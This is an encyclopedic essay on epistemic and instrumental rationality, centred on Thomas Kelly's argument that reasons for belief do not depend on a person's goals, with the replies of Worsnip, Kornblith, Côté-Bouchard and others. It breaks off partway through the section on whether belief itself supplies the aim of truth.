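# Epistemic and Instrumental Rationality, and Whether One Reduces to the Other

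## Judging a belief by its evidence and judging it by its results

Epistemic and instrumental rationality are two standards that philosophers use to judge what people think and do. A belief is epistemically rational when it fits the believer's evidence. A person is instrumentally rational when she takes suitable means to her ends, whatever they are. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, mostly use the first standard, while theorists of action and choice mostly use the second. Both standards apply to beliefs, however, because holding a belief has effects, such as calming someone's nerves or ending a friendship.

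On one influential view, epistemic rationality is a special case of instrumental rationality, and people ought to follow their evidence because doing so is a good way to reach certain goals, above all having true beliefs. Thomas Kelly argued against this view in a 2003 paper, *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, and much of the later debate is about whether his arguments succeed.

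### Kelly's two definitions

In Kelly's usage, a person is epistemically rational when she believes what her evidence strongly supports and does not believe what it makes improbable. Kelly's example is a detective who has strong evidence that the butler did it. She is epistemically rational if she believes on that evidence that the butler did it, but not if she concludes that he is innocent. Her belief in his guilt could be rational and still be false, since a clever enough murderer might have framed him.

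The other standard is instrumental rationality, which Kelly defines as "the rationality which one displays in taking the means to one's ends" (quoted in Selim Berker's 2011 Harvard seminar handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*). In Kelly's example, a listener at a talk wants to ask a question and must raise her hand to do so, which makes raising it instrumentally rational. A listener who wants to ask and knows she must raise her hand, but doesn't, fails by this standard, however good her beliefs are.

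"Taking the means to one's ends" is ambiguous, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) shows. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. If he intends to mix the contents with tonic, he is rational in the sense that his intentions and beliefs cohere. In another sense, he has no reason at all to mix that drink, since it would not give him what he wants. The word "rational" can therefore refer either to coherence among a person's attitudes or to the reasons the person actually has.

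### An athlete who would do better to believe she will win

The two standards usually agree. A driver who trusts her fuel gauge believes what her evidence supports, and that belief helps her get home. The standards differ when a belief is useful for some reason other than being true. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, describes an athlete who realises that optimistic beliefs about her abilities would make her perform better than pessimistic ones.

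Suppose an athlete's evidence, which is her recent form and that of her rivals, gives her a 20% chance of winning tomorrow's race. If she believes that she will win, she will push harder, and her chance will rise to 30%. Let V be the value of winning to her, and let K be whatever she loses by acquiring the belief and living with it. Her prospects are worth 0.2V without the belief and 0.3V − K with it. She is therefore better off with the belief whenever K is less than 0.1V, which could be a large amount for an ambitious athlete.

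The athlete's belief that she will win is not supported by her evidence, however much it helps her. Her chance of winning is 30%, so the belief is more than twice as likely to be false as true. Kelly also considers an athlete who has overwhelming evidence that she will do badly and believes on that basis that she will. She seems to be a rational believer even though her belief predictably frustrates her goal of doing well, and Kelly remarks that "her rationality would seem to be part of her problem."

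The example also works if we replace flat belief with credence, which is degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the athlete's chance of winning rises evenly with her confidence, from 20% at a credence of 0 to 30% at a credence of 1. At credence x, her chance is then 0.2 + 0.1x. Only one credence equals the chance it produces: 0.2 divided by 0.9, or about 0.22. An athlete who understands this effect and wants her confidence to match her chance of winning will adopt that credence. A higher credence would improve her chance of winning but would exceed what her evidence supports.

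*I Want To Believe*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes someone who will win a competition if she believes she can. Once she believes this, her belief is both useful and well supported, provided she knows that it fully makes itself true. The athlete is in a worse position because her belief can raise her chance of success only to 30%.

She may not need the belief at all. The essay *Conviction without self deception* compares two swimmers on the diving platform, one who knows that she has a 17% chance of winning and one who has worked herself up into certainty. Common wisdom holds that the certain swimmer will race harder. The essay replies that what drives her is a feeling of conviction, which a swimmer can learn to summon while still putting her chances at 17%. Whether this works is a question for psychology. Even if it does, the two standards remain distinct, and they still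 conflict for anyone who cannot summon the feeling without the belief. Lee (2024) discusses a graver case, a patient with a usually fatal illness, as a well-known example of apparent conflict between the standards.

### Belief, acquisition and search

The question "Would it be rational for the athlete to believe that she will win?" can be about at least two things, the belief itself or what she might do to acquire it. Kelly, following Eugene Mills, insists that these are separate questions. Hiring a hypnotist is an action, so the ordinary standards of means and ends apply to it. If he is reliable and costs her less than 0.1V in total, hiring him is instrumentally rational. But the resulting belief is as badly supported as it was before. Kelly compares this to the case of someone who has good reason to cause herself to act irrationally later. The later act is still irrational, even though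 she was rational to bring it about.

A belief can fit the evidence and also have good results. Kelly borrows an example from Richard Feldman in which someone offers a man a large sum of money if he comes to believe that the lights are on in his office. He can collect the money by walking over and turning them on, since he will then see that they are on and believe it. So a person can set out to acquire a belief for its rewards and end up with one that is fully supported by the evidence. Whether the rewards can also count in favour of the belief itself, as some philosophers hold, is a further question.

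Looking for evidence is also an action, and whether people have reason to do it depends on their goals. Alex Worsnip gives an example in *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*. Worsnip has no interest in how many unicycles there are in Mexico City, and so has no significant reason to spend time finding out. But if Worsnip happened to come across strong evidence that there are 5,327, there would be strong reason to believe it, and the lack of interest would be no reason to doubt it.

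A person can steer her beliefs by choosing what to investigate, without ever believing against her evidence. Kelly gives the example of a parent who cannot sleep without believing that a child has arrived safely, and who phones the child to gain that comforting belief. If the child answers, the belief rests on excellent evidence. Kelly extends this to someone who looks further into every topic where her present evidence is unwelcome and leaves alone those where it is pleasant. Over the years her beliefs will become more agreeable, yet at each moment she believes exactly what her evidence at that moment supports. By Kelly's definition she is perfectly epistemically rational throughout. There may still be something wrong with her, but the fault lies in how she inquires.

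People who write about the two standards sometimes confuse whether to look for evidence with what to believe once one has it. A LessWrong post, *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs*, credits Kelly's 2003 paper with the point that learning film spoilers is epistemically desirable because they improve one's model of the world. Kelly uses the ending of an unseen film to make a different point. He would rather not know how the film ends, and epistemic rationality does not require him to find out. But if he hears someone reveal the ending, he has a reason to believe it, regardless of his preference.

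### Reasons, and what a reduction would be

Much of the dispute is about reasons, meaning considerations that count for or against a response. An epistemic reason for or against believing a proposition is a consideration, usually a piece of evidence, that bears on whether the proposition is true. A practical reason for belief, if there is such a thing, comes from the benefits of holding the belief. Worsnip argues that ordinary speakers already grasp the difference. Suppose a friend says in July 2022 that the pandemic will be completely over by the following summer, and someone asks what reason there is to believe it. If she replies that the thought is comforting, she has misunderstood the question.

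Reasons also differ in whether they depend on a person's goals. The listener at the talk has a reason to raise a hand only because they want to ask a question. If someone else asks it and the listener no longer wants to, the reason is gone. Philosophers call such a reason hypothetical. A categorical reason is one that a person has whatever her goals are. Many people think moral reasons are categorical, so that even someone with no wish to spare a stranger has a reason not to torture him. At first sight, the detective's evidence against the butler also gives her a categorical reason, since it seems to remain a reason to believe he is guilty even if she loses all interest in the case. The main dispute is over whether this reason really is categorical.

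To say that epistemic rationality reduces to instrumental rationality is to say that it is instrumental rationality applied to a particular subject. Kelly's 2003 paper gives the example of a woman who gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid the flu. She is behaving rationally, but nobody explains her behaviour by positing a special "avoiding-the-flu rationality" alongside the usual kind. She is showing ordinary instrumental rationality in a matter that concerns the flu. According to the reductive view, which Kelly calls the instrumentalist conception, a person who believes what her evidence supports is also showing ordinary instrumental rationality, because following the evidence is her means to the goal of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods.

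This kind of reduction is compatible with the existence of epistemic rationality, and it doesn't recommend that the athlete be overconfident. An instrumentalist can say that her optimism serves one of her goals, winning, and works against another, having true beliefs about her prospects, and that "epistemically irrational" is our name for failing to serve the second goal. The woman who dreads needles also has conflicting goals, and nobody concludes that she is subject to two kinds of rationality. The athlete's case therefore shows that the two standards can yield different verdicts, but it doesn't refute the reduction. Refuting it would require an epistemic reason that remains even when a person has none of the goals it might serve. Such a reason would be categorical, and means-end reasoning yields only hypothetical reasons.

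Philosophers now commonly distinguish instrumental reason from instrumental rationality, much as in the petrol case. A person flouts instrumental reason if she has conclusive reason to pursue an end and fails to take a necessary means to it. She flouts instrumental rationality if she intends an end, believes that some step is necessary for it, and fails to intend that step. In his handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, Berker complains that Kelly regularly conflates the two, and that the difference matters for how the view is stated, because instrumental rationality in the strict sense governs intentions and a belief is not an intention. It is hard to see how rules about belief could be a special case of a rule about intentions.

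The complaint is fair, but the debate still has a point, because the reductive view can be recast as the claim that people have epistemic reasons because believing in line with them serves some goal. Worsnip frames the dispute this way and calls the view epistemic instrumentalism. Even then, Berker cautions that many philosophers would now say the listener's reason to raise a hand comes from having a reason to ask the question, and that merely having the goal is not enough.

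Instrumental rationality could in principle reduce to epistemic rationality instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the suggestion that a person who intends an end but refuses the means breaks a rule of theoretical rationality, the kind that governs belief, because intending to do something seems to involve beliefs about what one will do. Kelly's argument is not directed at this proposal, which has its own literature.

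### The same terms on LessWrong

Many readers first meet these terms outside academic philosophy, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's March 2009 essay *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, which became a standard reference in the online community around LessWrong. Yudkowsky defines epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values", which he also calls winning. His formal standards are probability theory for belief and decision theory for action.

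Yudkowsky's notion of epistemic rationality is wider than Kelly's. It covers the long-run project of improving one's accuracy, which includes gathering evidence and correcting one's biases, whereas Kelly's covers only whether a belief fits the evidence the person has now. The woman who investigates only unwelcome topics always meets Kelly's standard but might well fail Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also says that he cares about probabilistic updating because he expects it to bring people closer to accuracy, which sounds much like the means-end view that Kelly attacks.

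Some members of the community deny that epistemic and instrumental rationality can really conflict. They usually argue that nobody reliably achieves goals without an accurate picture of the world, so being good at achieving goals already includes being good at forming accurate beliefs. A commenter in the thread *Seq rerun: What do we mean by rationality* goes further and says that the only good reason to care about epistemic rationality is that it helps with instrumental rationality. Others accept that cases like the athlete's exist but attribute them to quirks of human psychology that a better-designed mind would not have.

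The argument from accurate models shows that true beliefs are generally useful, but the athlete is an exception. Anyone who calls her case a quirk concedes that the conflict is real for creatures with that quirk. People also come by plenty of harmful knowledge without looking for it, so the conflict can arise even if, as some say, it is never rational to seek such knowledge. Even if the two standards never disagreed about a belief, neither would necessarily reduce to the other, because two rules can give the same answer every time for different reasons.

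## The view that rational belief is a means to a goal

Epistemic instrumentalists and their opponents agree that a satellite photograph of a storm gives a sailor a reason to believe that a storm is coming. In Worsnip's framing, they disagree about whether it does so at least partly in virtue of her goals. Anti-instrumentalists say that it doesn't, but they need not hold that true beliefs are valuable in themselves, since a consideration might count in favour of a belief even if the belief is not worth having.

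Definitions of the view differ on whether the goal must be the believer's own. Bondy (2012), in *A Philosophical Examination of the Instrumental Conception of the Epistemic Rationality*, examines a definition on which beliefs are epistemically rational insofar as they promote an epistemic goal and irrational insofar as they fail to, and finds it unsatisfactory as a general account. A teacher could apply this standard to a pupil with no interest in the truth, much as a chess coach can mark a move as bad when the player is trying to lose. But the mark gives that player no reason to move differently. Goals give a believer reasons only if the believer has those goals, and Kelly attacks the version of the view that requires the believer to have them.

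### From Quine's engineering to Kornblith's toasters

The view owes much of its appeal to W. V. Quine, who proposed in 1969 that epistemology become a branch of psychology that studies how people get from sensory stimulation to a theory of the world. The proposal followed from his naturalism, the doctrine that science, rather than any philosophy prior to it, identifies and describes reality. *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* presents this as perhaps Quine's most succinct formulation of the doctrine. Jaegwon Kim objected that Quine's project was no longer epistemology. He argued that science can tell us how people acquire their beliefs but not what justifies them, and that a theory without justification also leaves out knowledge.

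Quine held that normative epistemology is a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". Wrenn (2006), in *Epistemology as Engineering?*, develops the comparison. Civil engineers use physics, geology and economics to tell good bridge designs from bad ones, given what the bridge is for. A good bridge for pedestrians may be a bad one for cars. Quine thought we can similarly use mathematics to expose the gambler's fallacy and psychology to expose wishful thinking, given that the aim is truth or, more cautiously, prediction. On this view, once we state the aim, the remaining questions are factual.

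Richard Foley stated the aim more exactly in 1987. Côté-Bouchard's *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* quotes his description of a distinctly epistemic goal, which is now to believe true propositions and now not to believe false ones. If a person has this goal and would think on careful reflection that something is an effective means to it, then, other things being equal, it is epistemically rational for him to bring that thing about. One purpose of the word "now" is to guard against cases in which one bad belief would lead to many true ones later.

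The goal must include both believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, because someone who wanted only the first could do no better than to believe everything, and someone who wanted only the second could believe nothing. A simple model shows how the two aims might combine. Suppose that a true belief has value 1 for a person, a false one has value −c, and suspending judgement has value 0. If her evidence makes a proposition probable to degree p, believing it has an expected value of p − (1 − p)c, which is positive when p exceeds c/(1 + c). If c is 1, she should believe whatever is more likely than not. If she thinks a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, she should believe only what is more than 90% probable. Evidence matters in this model because it affects the chance that a belief will serve her goal. The model also implies that two people with the same evidence may rationally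 differ because they fear error to different degrees, and an instrumentalist must either accept this implication or explain it away.

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, applied this approach to the rules of scientific method. In 1990 he described the normative rules of epistemology as "hypothetical imperatives, linking means and end". On this account, "test a new drug against a placebo" is advice for people who want to find out whether the drug works. They are justified in following the advice to the extent that they have good reason to believe it will promote the ends of inquiry. The record of past trials can provide evidence for or against the advice.

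None of this explains why truth should be anyone's goal. Kornblith (1993), in *Epistemic Normativity*, asks whether Quine was only observing that many people want truth or whether something about true belief gives us reason to want it. He first rejects the suggestion, which he finds in Alvin Goldman's work, that the meaning of words like "justified" provides the answer. He follows Stephen Stich, who imagined a culture whose people reason very differently from us and whose words for good reasoning fit their practice as well as ours fit our own. Knowing what both sets of words mean would not help anyone decide how to reason.

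Kornblith appeals to desire instead. He doubts that all human beings share any particular goal, so his proposal requires only that a person value something. A shopper choosing between two toasters, for example, has to work out what would follow from buying each one, how much she values those results, and which total is greater. If her mind produced whatever beliefs made her happiest, she could easily misjudge the toasters and buy the wrong one. The same is true of other choices and values. So anyone who values anything has a practical reason to want a mind that reliably produces true beliefs, even if she doesn't care about truth for its own sake.

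Kornblith directs this argument against Stich, who proposed to judge ways of forming beliefs by everything the person intrinsically values. Kornblith assumes that someone who met Stich's standard would have mostly false beliefs. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, sees no reason to grant this. A person might be accurate about toasters, oncoming cars and steep drops while flattering herself about her popularity. Whether people can keep accurate and inaccurate beliefs separate in this way is an empirical question, but if they can, the mixture might serve their goals better. McGrath also points out that wanting accurate beliefs in general differs from having a reason to believe a particular proposition on particular evidence. Kornblith's argument bears most directly on the general want, and it needs a further step, through the value of general policies, to reach the particular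 reason.

### Three candidates for the goal

An instrumentalist has to say which goals epistemic reasons depend on. Worsnip considers one answer, the goal of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, whatever the subject. This would explain why evidence on any topic gives people a reason for belief. It would also explain what makes such reasons epistemic, since they would be the ones that concern this goal.

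The difficulty is that many people seem to want the truth about some matters but not about everything. Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, observes that for the proposal to cover every case, everyone would always have to be interested in the truth about every proposition. Sharadin cites Marian David, who calls the idea that people have a standing desire for true beliefs a "somewhat daring empirical claim about human psychology". Wanting all truths would also give people reasons they don't seem to have, such as a reason to count the unicycles in Mexico City.

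An instrumentalist could appeal instead to a person's goal of answering particular questions, such as whether there is intelligent life on other planets or when the café opens. People do have such goals, and these goals explain why someone who wants coffee should believe the sign on the café door. But the proposal makes reasons for belief depend on curiosity. If someone gets strong evidence for a claim that doesn't interest her, believing the claim serves no such goal, so she apparently has no reason to believe it. Kelly's best-known objection starts from such cases, which philosophers call cases of epistemic indifference.

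Worsnip's remaining candidate is practical goals, such as living a long and healthy life or getting a cup of coffee. True beliefs help people predict events and the results of their actions, and following the evidence is a good way to get true beliefs. Everyone has practical goals, so this proposal doesn't require anyone to love truth. But it still has trouble with useless truths, and more trouble with truths that would harm the believer.

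This view also makes it hard to say what is distinctively epistemic about epistemic reasons. Worsnip gives the example of someone who gets good evidence that she may soon lose her job. Believing it would let her start looking for other work, which serves her goal of avoiding long-term unemployment, but it would also provoke an anxiety disorder she is trying to manage. If her reasons for belief come from her practical goals, then she has one reason to believe that she may lose her job and another reason, of exactly the same kind, not to believe it. Yet there seems to be a sense of "ought" in which what she ought to believe depends on her evidence and not on her anxiety. It is hard to see how practical goals alone could yield that sense.

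Kornblith makes a similar complaint about Stich. If a belief's epistemic standing depended on everything a person values, it would be contradictory to call a belief epistemically improper but worth acquiring for the sake of world peace, and it isn't. Kornblith's solution is that people have practical reasons to use a standard that ignores most of their practical goals. People who let their hopes influence their calculations calculate badly, so they do better to judge their ways of forming beliefs mainly by whether those ways lead to truth. By that standard, the worker should believe that she may lose her job, and her anxiety is irrelevant. But it remains unclear why she should apply the standard when ignoring it would suit her better.

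### What the norms require and why they bind

Following Lockard, Côté-Bouchard divides instrumentalists into intellectualists, who count only epistemic goals such as believing truths, and pragmatists, who count goals of every kind. By this test Foley is an intellectualist and Kornblith is a pragmatist, even though Kornblith ends up recommending truth.

Côté-Bouchard also distinguishes what epistemic norms require from why anyone has reason to comply with them. Norm-instrumentalism is the view that to be epistemically rational is to take the means to one's epistemic ends. Source-instrumentalism is the view that people have reason to follow epistemic norms, whatever these require, because, and to the extent that, doing so is a means to their ends. Müller and Díaz (2025), in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, consider where epistemic norms get their authority to be among the most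 central questions in the field.

Neither view implies the other, as Côté-Bouchard shows by analogy with divine command theories of morality. One believer might think that morality consists in obeying God's commands, and that people have reason to obey because obedience makes human life go well. Another might think that morality consists in maximising happiness, and that people have reason to do so because God commands it. Similarly, a philosopher could hold both that epistemic rationality consists only in following the evidence, whatever one's goals, and that the only reason to follow it is that doing so serves one's goals.

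Many writers move between the two views without noticing. Côté-Bouchard finds both in Laudan and in Kelly's account of the view he attacks. The difference matters for the worrier. A source-instrumentalist can say that her evidence determines what epistemic norms require of her, while her goals determine whether she has any reason to comply. This gives Worsnip an "ought" to which her anxiety is irrelevant, but she may have no reason to follow it. A norm-instrumentalist cannot appeal to the worrier's practical goals at all, because norm-instrumentalism is a theory of epistemic rationality, and taking the means to practical ends is practical rationality.

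### The case for instrumentalism

According to *Against universal epistemic instrumentalism*, the main motivation for instrumentalism may be its promise of a metaphysics that fits with natural science. Kelly acknowledges the attraction. Many philosophers see nothing scientifically suspect in a thirsty person's reason to drink, and if epistemic reasons are of the same kind, they shouldn't be suspect either. Côté-Bouchard notes that this argument supports only source-instrumentalism. Someone could accept that epistemic norms concern means and ends and still think it a brute, non-natural fact that people ought to follow them.

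Wrenn distinguishes seven versions of the objection that a scientific epistemology cannot be normative, and concludes that Quine's reply, which compares epistemology with engineering, answers only the four simplest on its own. Engineers can evaluate and prescribe once they have a goal, but engineering seems ill suited to show that a goal is worthwhile in itself. In Wrenn's example, people who want to get the most out of their heroin and people who want to get the most out of their dinner are both advised to do it with friends. The advice may be sound in both cases, but the heroin users' goal is not worth having. A technology of truth-seeking would similarly leave open whether truth is worth seeking.

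Worsnip questions whether goals are a less mysterious starting point than evidence, by comparing two principles:

- (E) If a person's evidence supports a proposition, she has a strong reason to believe it.
- (G) If believing a proposition would further a person's goals, she has a strong reason to believe it.

Instrumentalists use G to explain E, but they say little in favour of G itself. Both principles have the same form, since each links a condition to a reason for belief. If it is mysterious how evidence could give someone a reason, it should be equally mysterious how a goal could. An instrumentalist might reply that facts about goals are at least more familiar to science than facts about which beliefs the evidence supports. But she needs the facts about support too, because they determine which beliefs someone pursuing truth should form, and she doesn't claim that they depend on anyone's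 goals.

G is not obviously true either. McGrath mentions Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on any radio he finds but seems to have no reason to do so. McGrath suggests that the instrumentalist could start from the aims people have reason to have. This handles Quinn's example, but it gives up the idea that desires alone are enough to explain reasons.

Some opponents go further and argue that there could be no hypothetical norms of any kind without categorical epistemic ones. *Hypothetical and Categorical Epistemic Normativity* replies on the instrumentalist's behalf that this argument assumes a person can have justified beliefs only if epistemic norms bind her. Someone who rejects categorical epistemic norms can consistently deny that assumption.

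Instrumentalists also claim that their view is simpler, because it traces reasons for belief and reasons for action to the same source. Worsnip replies that belief is less like action than like fear, hope, regret and admiration, which are also attitudes towards an object and which people also have reasons for. If a tiger is about to pounce, and tigers can smell fear and are more likely to attack someone who is afraid, fear might serve none of the person's goals. The tiger's bared teeth are still a reason to be afraid. Worsnip concludes that a reason for an attitude is a consideration that bears on whether the attitude is fitting, meaning whether its object merits it, as the tiger merits fear and a proposition can merit belief. If this is right, a theory of reasons has to include some that don't depend on goals, and instrumentalism about belief does much less to simplify it. An instrumentalist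 could deny that there is any reason to fear this tiger, but few people would find that plausible.

Cowie (2014), in *In defence of instrumentalism about epistemic normativity*, concedes that the traditional arguments from naturalism and motivation have little force against opponents, and offers an argument from coincidence instead. Believing what the evidence supports is extremely useful. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". If evidence also gives people reasons for belief that have nothing to do with usefulness, it is a coincidence that those reasons favour such a useful way of forming beliefs. Cowie thinks this coincidence needs an explanation and that anti-instrumentalists cannot give one. Instrumentalists don't need to, because on their view the reasons come from the usefulness.

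McGrath holds that people have epistemic reasons that do not come from the benefits of following epistemic norms, and that they also have practical reasons to follow those norms. Cowie finds this combination suspicious. A defender of it can begin by explaining why following epistemic norms is useful. Evidence indicates what is true, and people who act on true beliefs tend to get what they want. Cowie could reply that this still doesn't explain why evidence should give people reasons for belief that don't depend on these benefits.

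Worsnip's treatment of fear suggests a better response. Fear's general function is to make creatures avoid danger, so fearing what merits fear is usually useful. But the tiger's teeth are a reason to be afraid even when fear would make things worse. If the match between fitting fear and useful fear isn't a problem, it is hard to see why the same match should be a problem for belief. Cowie considers responses to his argument and finds them inadequate, but this parallel is a serious challenge to it. The match for belief is also imperfect, as the overconfident athlete shows, and anyone who derives epistemic reasons from usefulness has to explain why those reasons remain when the usefulness is gone.

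### Moral reasons and their companions in guilt

The dispute matters to moral philosophers because of an argument about categorical reasons. Moral error theorists think that moral judgements presuppose categorical reasons for action, that such reasons would be too strange to exist, and that moral judgements are therefore mistaken. Terence Cuneo and Philip Stratton-Lake reply that reasons for belief are categorical too, and Hilary Putnam and Derek Parfit have defended related lines of thought. Philosophers call this a companions-in-guilt argument. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, sets it out roughly as follows:

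1. Error theorists regard moral reasons as metaphysically problematic because they are categorical.
2. But epistemic reasons are categorical.
3. And there are epistemic reasons.
4. So there are categorical reasons.
5. So the fact that moral reasons would be categorical does not justify scepticism about them.

Instrumentalists reject step 2. If the evidence against the butler is a reason for the detective only because she wants to solve the murder, it doesn't make categorical moral reasons seem less strange. An error theorist therefore has a motive to be an instrumentalist about belief. She could reject step 3 instead, but then she would have to say that nobody has an epistemic reason to believe the error theory. Cuneo argues that denying epistemic reasons is self-defeating.

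In a separate paper, Cowie attacks the argument without relying on instrumentalism. He grants for the sake of argument that epistemic reasons exist and are categorical, and questions the step from 4 to 5. If epistemic reasons have some special feature that assures us they exist, such as being self-defeating to deny, moral reasons may lack that feature and remain doubtful. If epistemic reasons have no such feature, the defender of morality might as well argue for moral reasons directly.

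Cosker-Rowland replies that being a reason is the same relation in both cases and only the things it relates differ. Suppose someone is drowning and only I can save her. This fact is a reason both to believe that she will die without my help and to save her, and "reason" seems to mean the same thing in both uses. If so, someone who already accepts epistemic reasons only adds more things of the same kind by accepting moral ones. A preference for fewer things of that kind is a weak ground for concluding that much of ordinary moral thought is mistaken.

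Cosker-Rowland compares this to a father who finds that his young daughter inexplicably knows the population and favourite dish of a remote island. He should remain sceptical about clairvoyance in general, but he should not be surprised if she gets the next question about the island right.

This reply may meet Cowie's objection, but it doesn't help against an instrumentalist, who denies that epistemic reasons are categorical in the first place.

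## Kelly's argument that reasons for belief do not depend on goals

Suppose two people know that all of the many emeralds examined so far have been green. Kelly thinks both then have a strong reason to believe the next emerald will be green, however much their goals differ. Instrumental reasons, by contrast, seem to depend on a person's goals, since only a listener who wants to ask a question has a reason to raise a hand.

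In *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, Berker notes that people treat epistemic reasons as categorical both when they talk to others and when they think for themselves. Someone who wants to convince a friend of a claim about the next emerald describes the emeralds already examined. She doesn't first ask what the friend wants out of life, as she might before recommending a career. Even Kornblith, who traces the authority of epistemic norms to people's desires, accepts this practice. McGrath quotes him as writing that when someone calls a belief of his unjustified, "this gives me a reason for me to give up that belief".

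In private thought, too, people attend to the evidence and rarely to their aims. Worsnip adds that evidence can persuade someone without help from a goal. For example, a person who comes across strong evidence about the number of unicycles in Mexico City will usually just believe what it supports. Worsnip admits that what moves people doesn't settle what they have reason to believe. But if evidence gave people reasons only because of their goals, it would be odd for those goals to play no part when the evidence persuades them.

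Instrumentalists can reply that epistemic reasons look categorical only because everyone, or nearly everyone, wants the truth. Berker compares this reply to Kant's view of prudence. Kant held that advice about how to be happy is hypothetical, since it depends on wanting happiness, but that advisers can leave out "if you want to be happy" because everyone does. A doctor, for example, tells a patient to stop smoking without asking whether the patient wants to live. People may likewise cite the emeralds without asking about goals because they take the goal of truth for granted.

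This is a good reply to the argument from ordinary practice, because we can't tell from the way people talk alone whether a reason is categorical or is hypothetical with a condition that everybody meets. Kelly therefore denies that everybody meets the condition. He wants the truth about many things, but he doesn't have the general goal of believing the truth whatever the subject, and he doubts that other people do. If a person lacks the goal on even one subject, we can ask whether evidence on that subject still gives her a reason to believe something.

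### The argument and its cases

Kelly's argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A person has an instrumental reason to believe a proposition only if believing it would serve a goal that she actually has.
2. People sometimes have epistemic reasons to believe propositions when believing them would serve no goal that they actually have.
3. So some epistemic reasons are not instrumental reasons.

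The conclusion is enough to refute the instrumentalist conception, which makes all epistemic rationality a kind of instrumental rationality. It still allows a mixed view, on which evidence gives goal-based reasons to people who care about a question and some other kind of reason to people who don't. Kelly also answers the mixed view, drawing on his cases.

Kelly's best-known examples are whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed and whether Hubert Humphrey, the American vice-president, was an only child. He is completely indifferent to both questions. In a passage that Müller and Díaz quote, he says he doesn't prefer having true beliefs about them to having no beliefs, or even to having false ones. Believing the truth about Russell's handedness would not advance any goal of his, "cognitive or otherwise". Yet if he stumbles on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he has strong reasons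 to believe it. Kelly adds that these reasons are no different from the ones he would have had if he had looked for the same evidence out of curiosity. This counts against the mixed view, since the reason seems to be the same whether or not the person cares about the question.

Lockard, in *Epistemic instrumentalism*, broadly agrees with Kelly's objections but complains that Kelly conflates the intellectualist and pragmatist forms of instrumentalism. The Russell case, as Kelly describes it, counts against both forms, because with the words "cognitive or otherwise" he rules out practical goals as well as the goal of truth.

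Another example is whether a particular street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. Suppose that Kelly and a local courier see the same photograph of the street's one-way sign. The courier has an instrumental reason to believe what the sign indicates, since otherwise she may drive into oncoming traffic. Kelly has no such reason, because the street does not matter to him. But the photograph is equally good evidence for both of them, and it would be strange to say that only the courier has a reason to believe that the street is one-way.

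Kelly's final case is the unseen film. Here he is not indifferent, because he has a goal that a true belief would frustrate.

These cases are easier to separate with a table of values that extends the earlier model of true and false beliefs. As before, p is the probability of the proposition given the evidence, and having no belief about it is worth 0.

| Attitude to the question | Value of a true belief | Value of a false belief | Expected value of believing |
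|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the truth | 1 | −c | p − (1 − p)c |
| Only dislikes being wrong | 0 | −c | −(1 − p)c |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants not to know | −1 | 0 | −p |

Better evidence makes a belief more likely to serve the goals of someone who wants the truth, but it makes no difference for someone who is indifferent to the truth. A person who only dislikes being wrong never gains by believing, since having no opinion is a safer way to avoid error. To derive a reason to believe from a person's goals, an instrumentalist must therefore show that the person prefers a true belief both to a false one and to no belief at all.

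The film-goer's case is worse for the instrumentalist. Suppose a rumour makes it 60% probable that the hero dies, and a friend who has seen the film then tells the film-goer that he does, raising the probability to 95%. The expected value of believing that he dies falls from −0.6 to −0.95. So, given her goals, better evidence gives her a stronger reason not to believe it. But the friend's word is surely a better reason to believe it than the rumour is.

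An instrumentalist could say that the film-goer does want the truth about the ending, as she does about everything, but wants to be surprised even more. Berker answers that this reply may work for the film case but not for the trivial cases. If Kelly secretly wanted the truth about Russell's handedness, it is hard to see what other goal could outweigh that desire.

### Why people avoid spoilers

People who dread spoilers avoid them by staying off the internet for a day or leaving the room when colleagues start discussing last night's episode. Kelly thinks this would be pointless if reasons for belief depended on wanting the truth. A person who didn't want to know the ending would then have no reason to believe anything she overheard about it, so she would have no reasons to avoid. But people have reasons for belief even when they are indifferent to the truth or want to remain ignorant, and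 they can avoid those reasons only by avoiding the evidence.

Another explanation of the behaviour is that the film-goer fears ending up with the belief, which hearing the ending is likely to cause whether or not it gives her a reason to hold it. People also cover their ears against a catchy tune, and no one thinks the tune gives them a reason to hum it. So an instrumentalist can agree that avoiding spoilers is sensible without accepting that spoilers give reasons to people who don't want them.

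But the film-goer is selective about whom she avoids. She should avoid a friend who has seen the film, because the friend's word is good evidence, but she has little need to avoid a joker who makes up endings at random. An instrumentalist could answer that this shows only how people's minds respond to good evidence. Her avoidance therefore supports Kelly less than our judgment about the case where she hears the ending anyway. Suppose her friend tells her that the hero dies, and she says, "I have no reason to believe that, because I didn't want to know." She seems to have misunderstood what a reason to believe something is. Premise 2 requires only that she have some reason to believe it, not that she ought to believe it all things considered, with her evening's enjoyment at stake.

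### Whether belief supplies the goal

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. A person can imagine that it is raining without caring whether it is, but if she believes that it is raining and it isn't, something has gone wrong. An instrumentalist might infer that anyone who has a belief about Russell's handedness thereby aims to be right about it. If so, nobody is wholly indifferent to whether their own beliefs are true.

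Kelly has two answers. One is that a person can have a reason to believe something before she has the aim. Someone with no belief either way about whether Russell was left-handed would not yet have the aim, but strong evidence that he was would already give her a reason to believe it.

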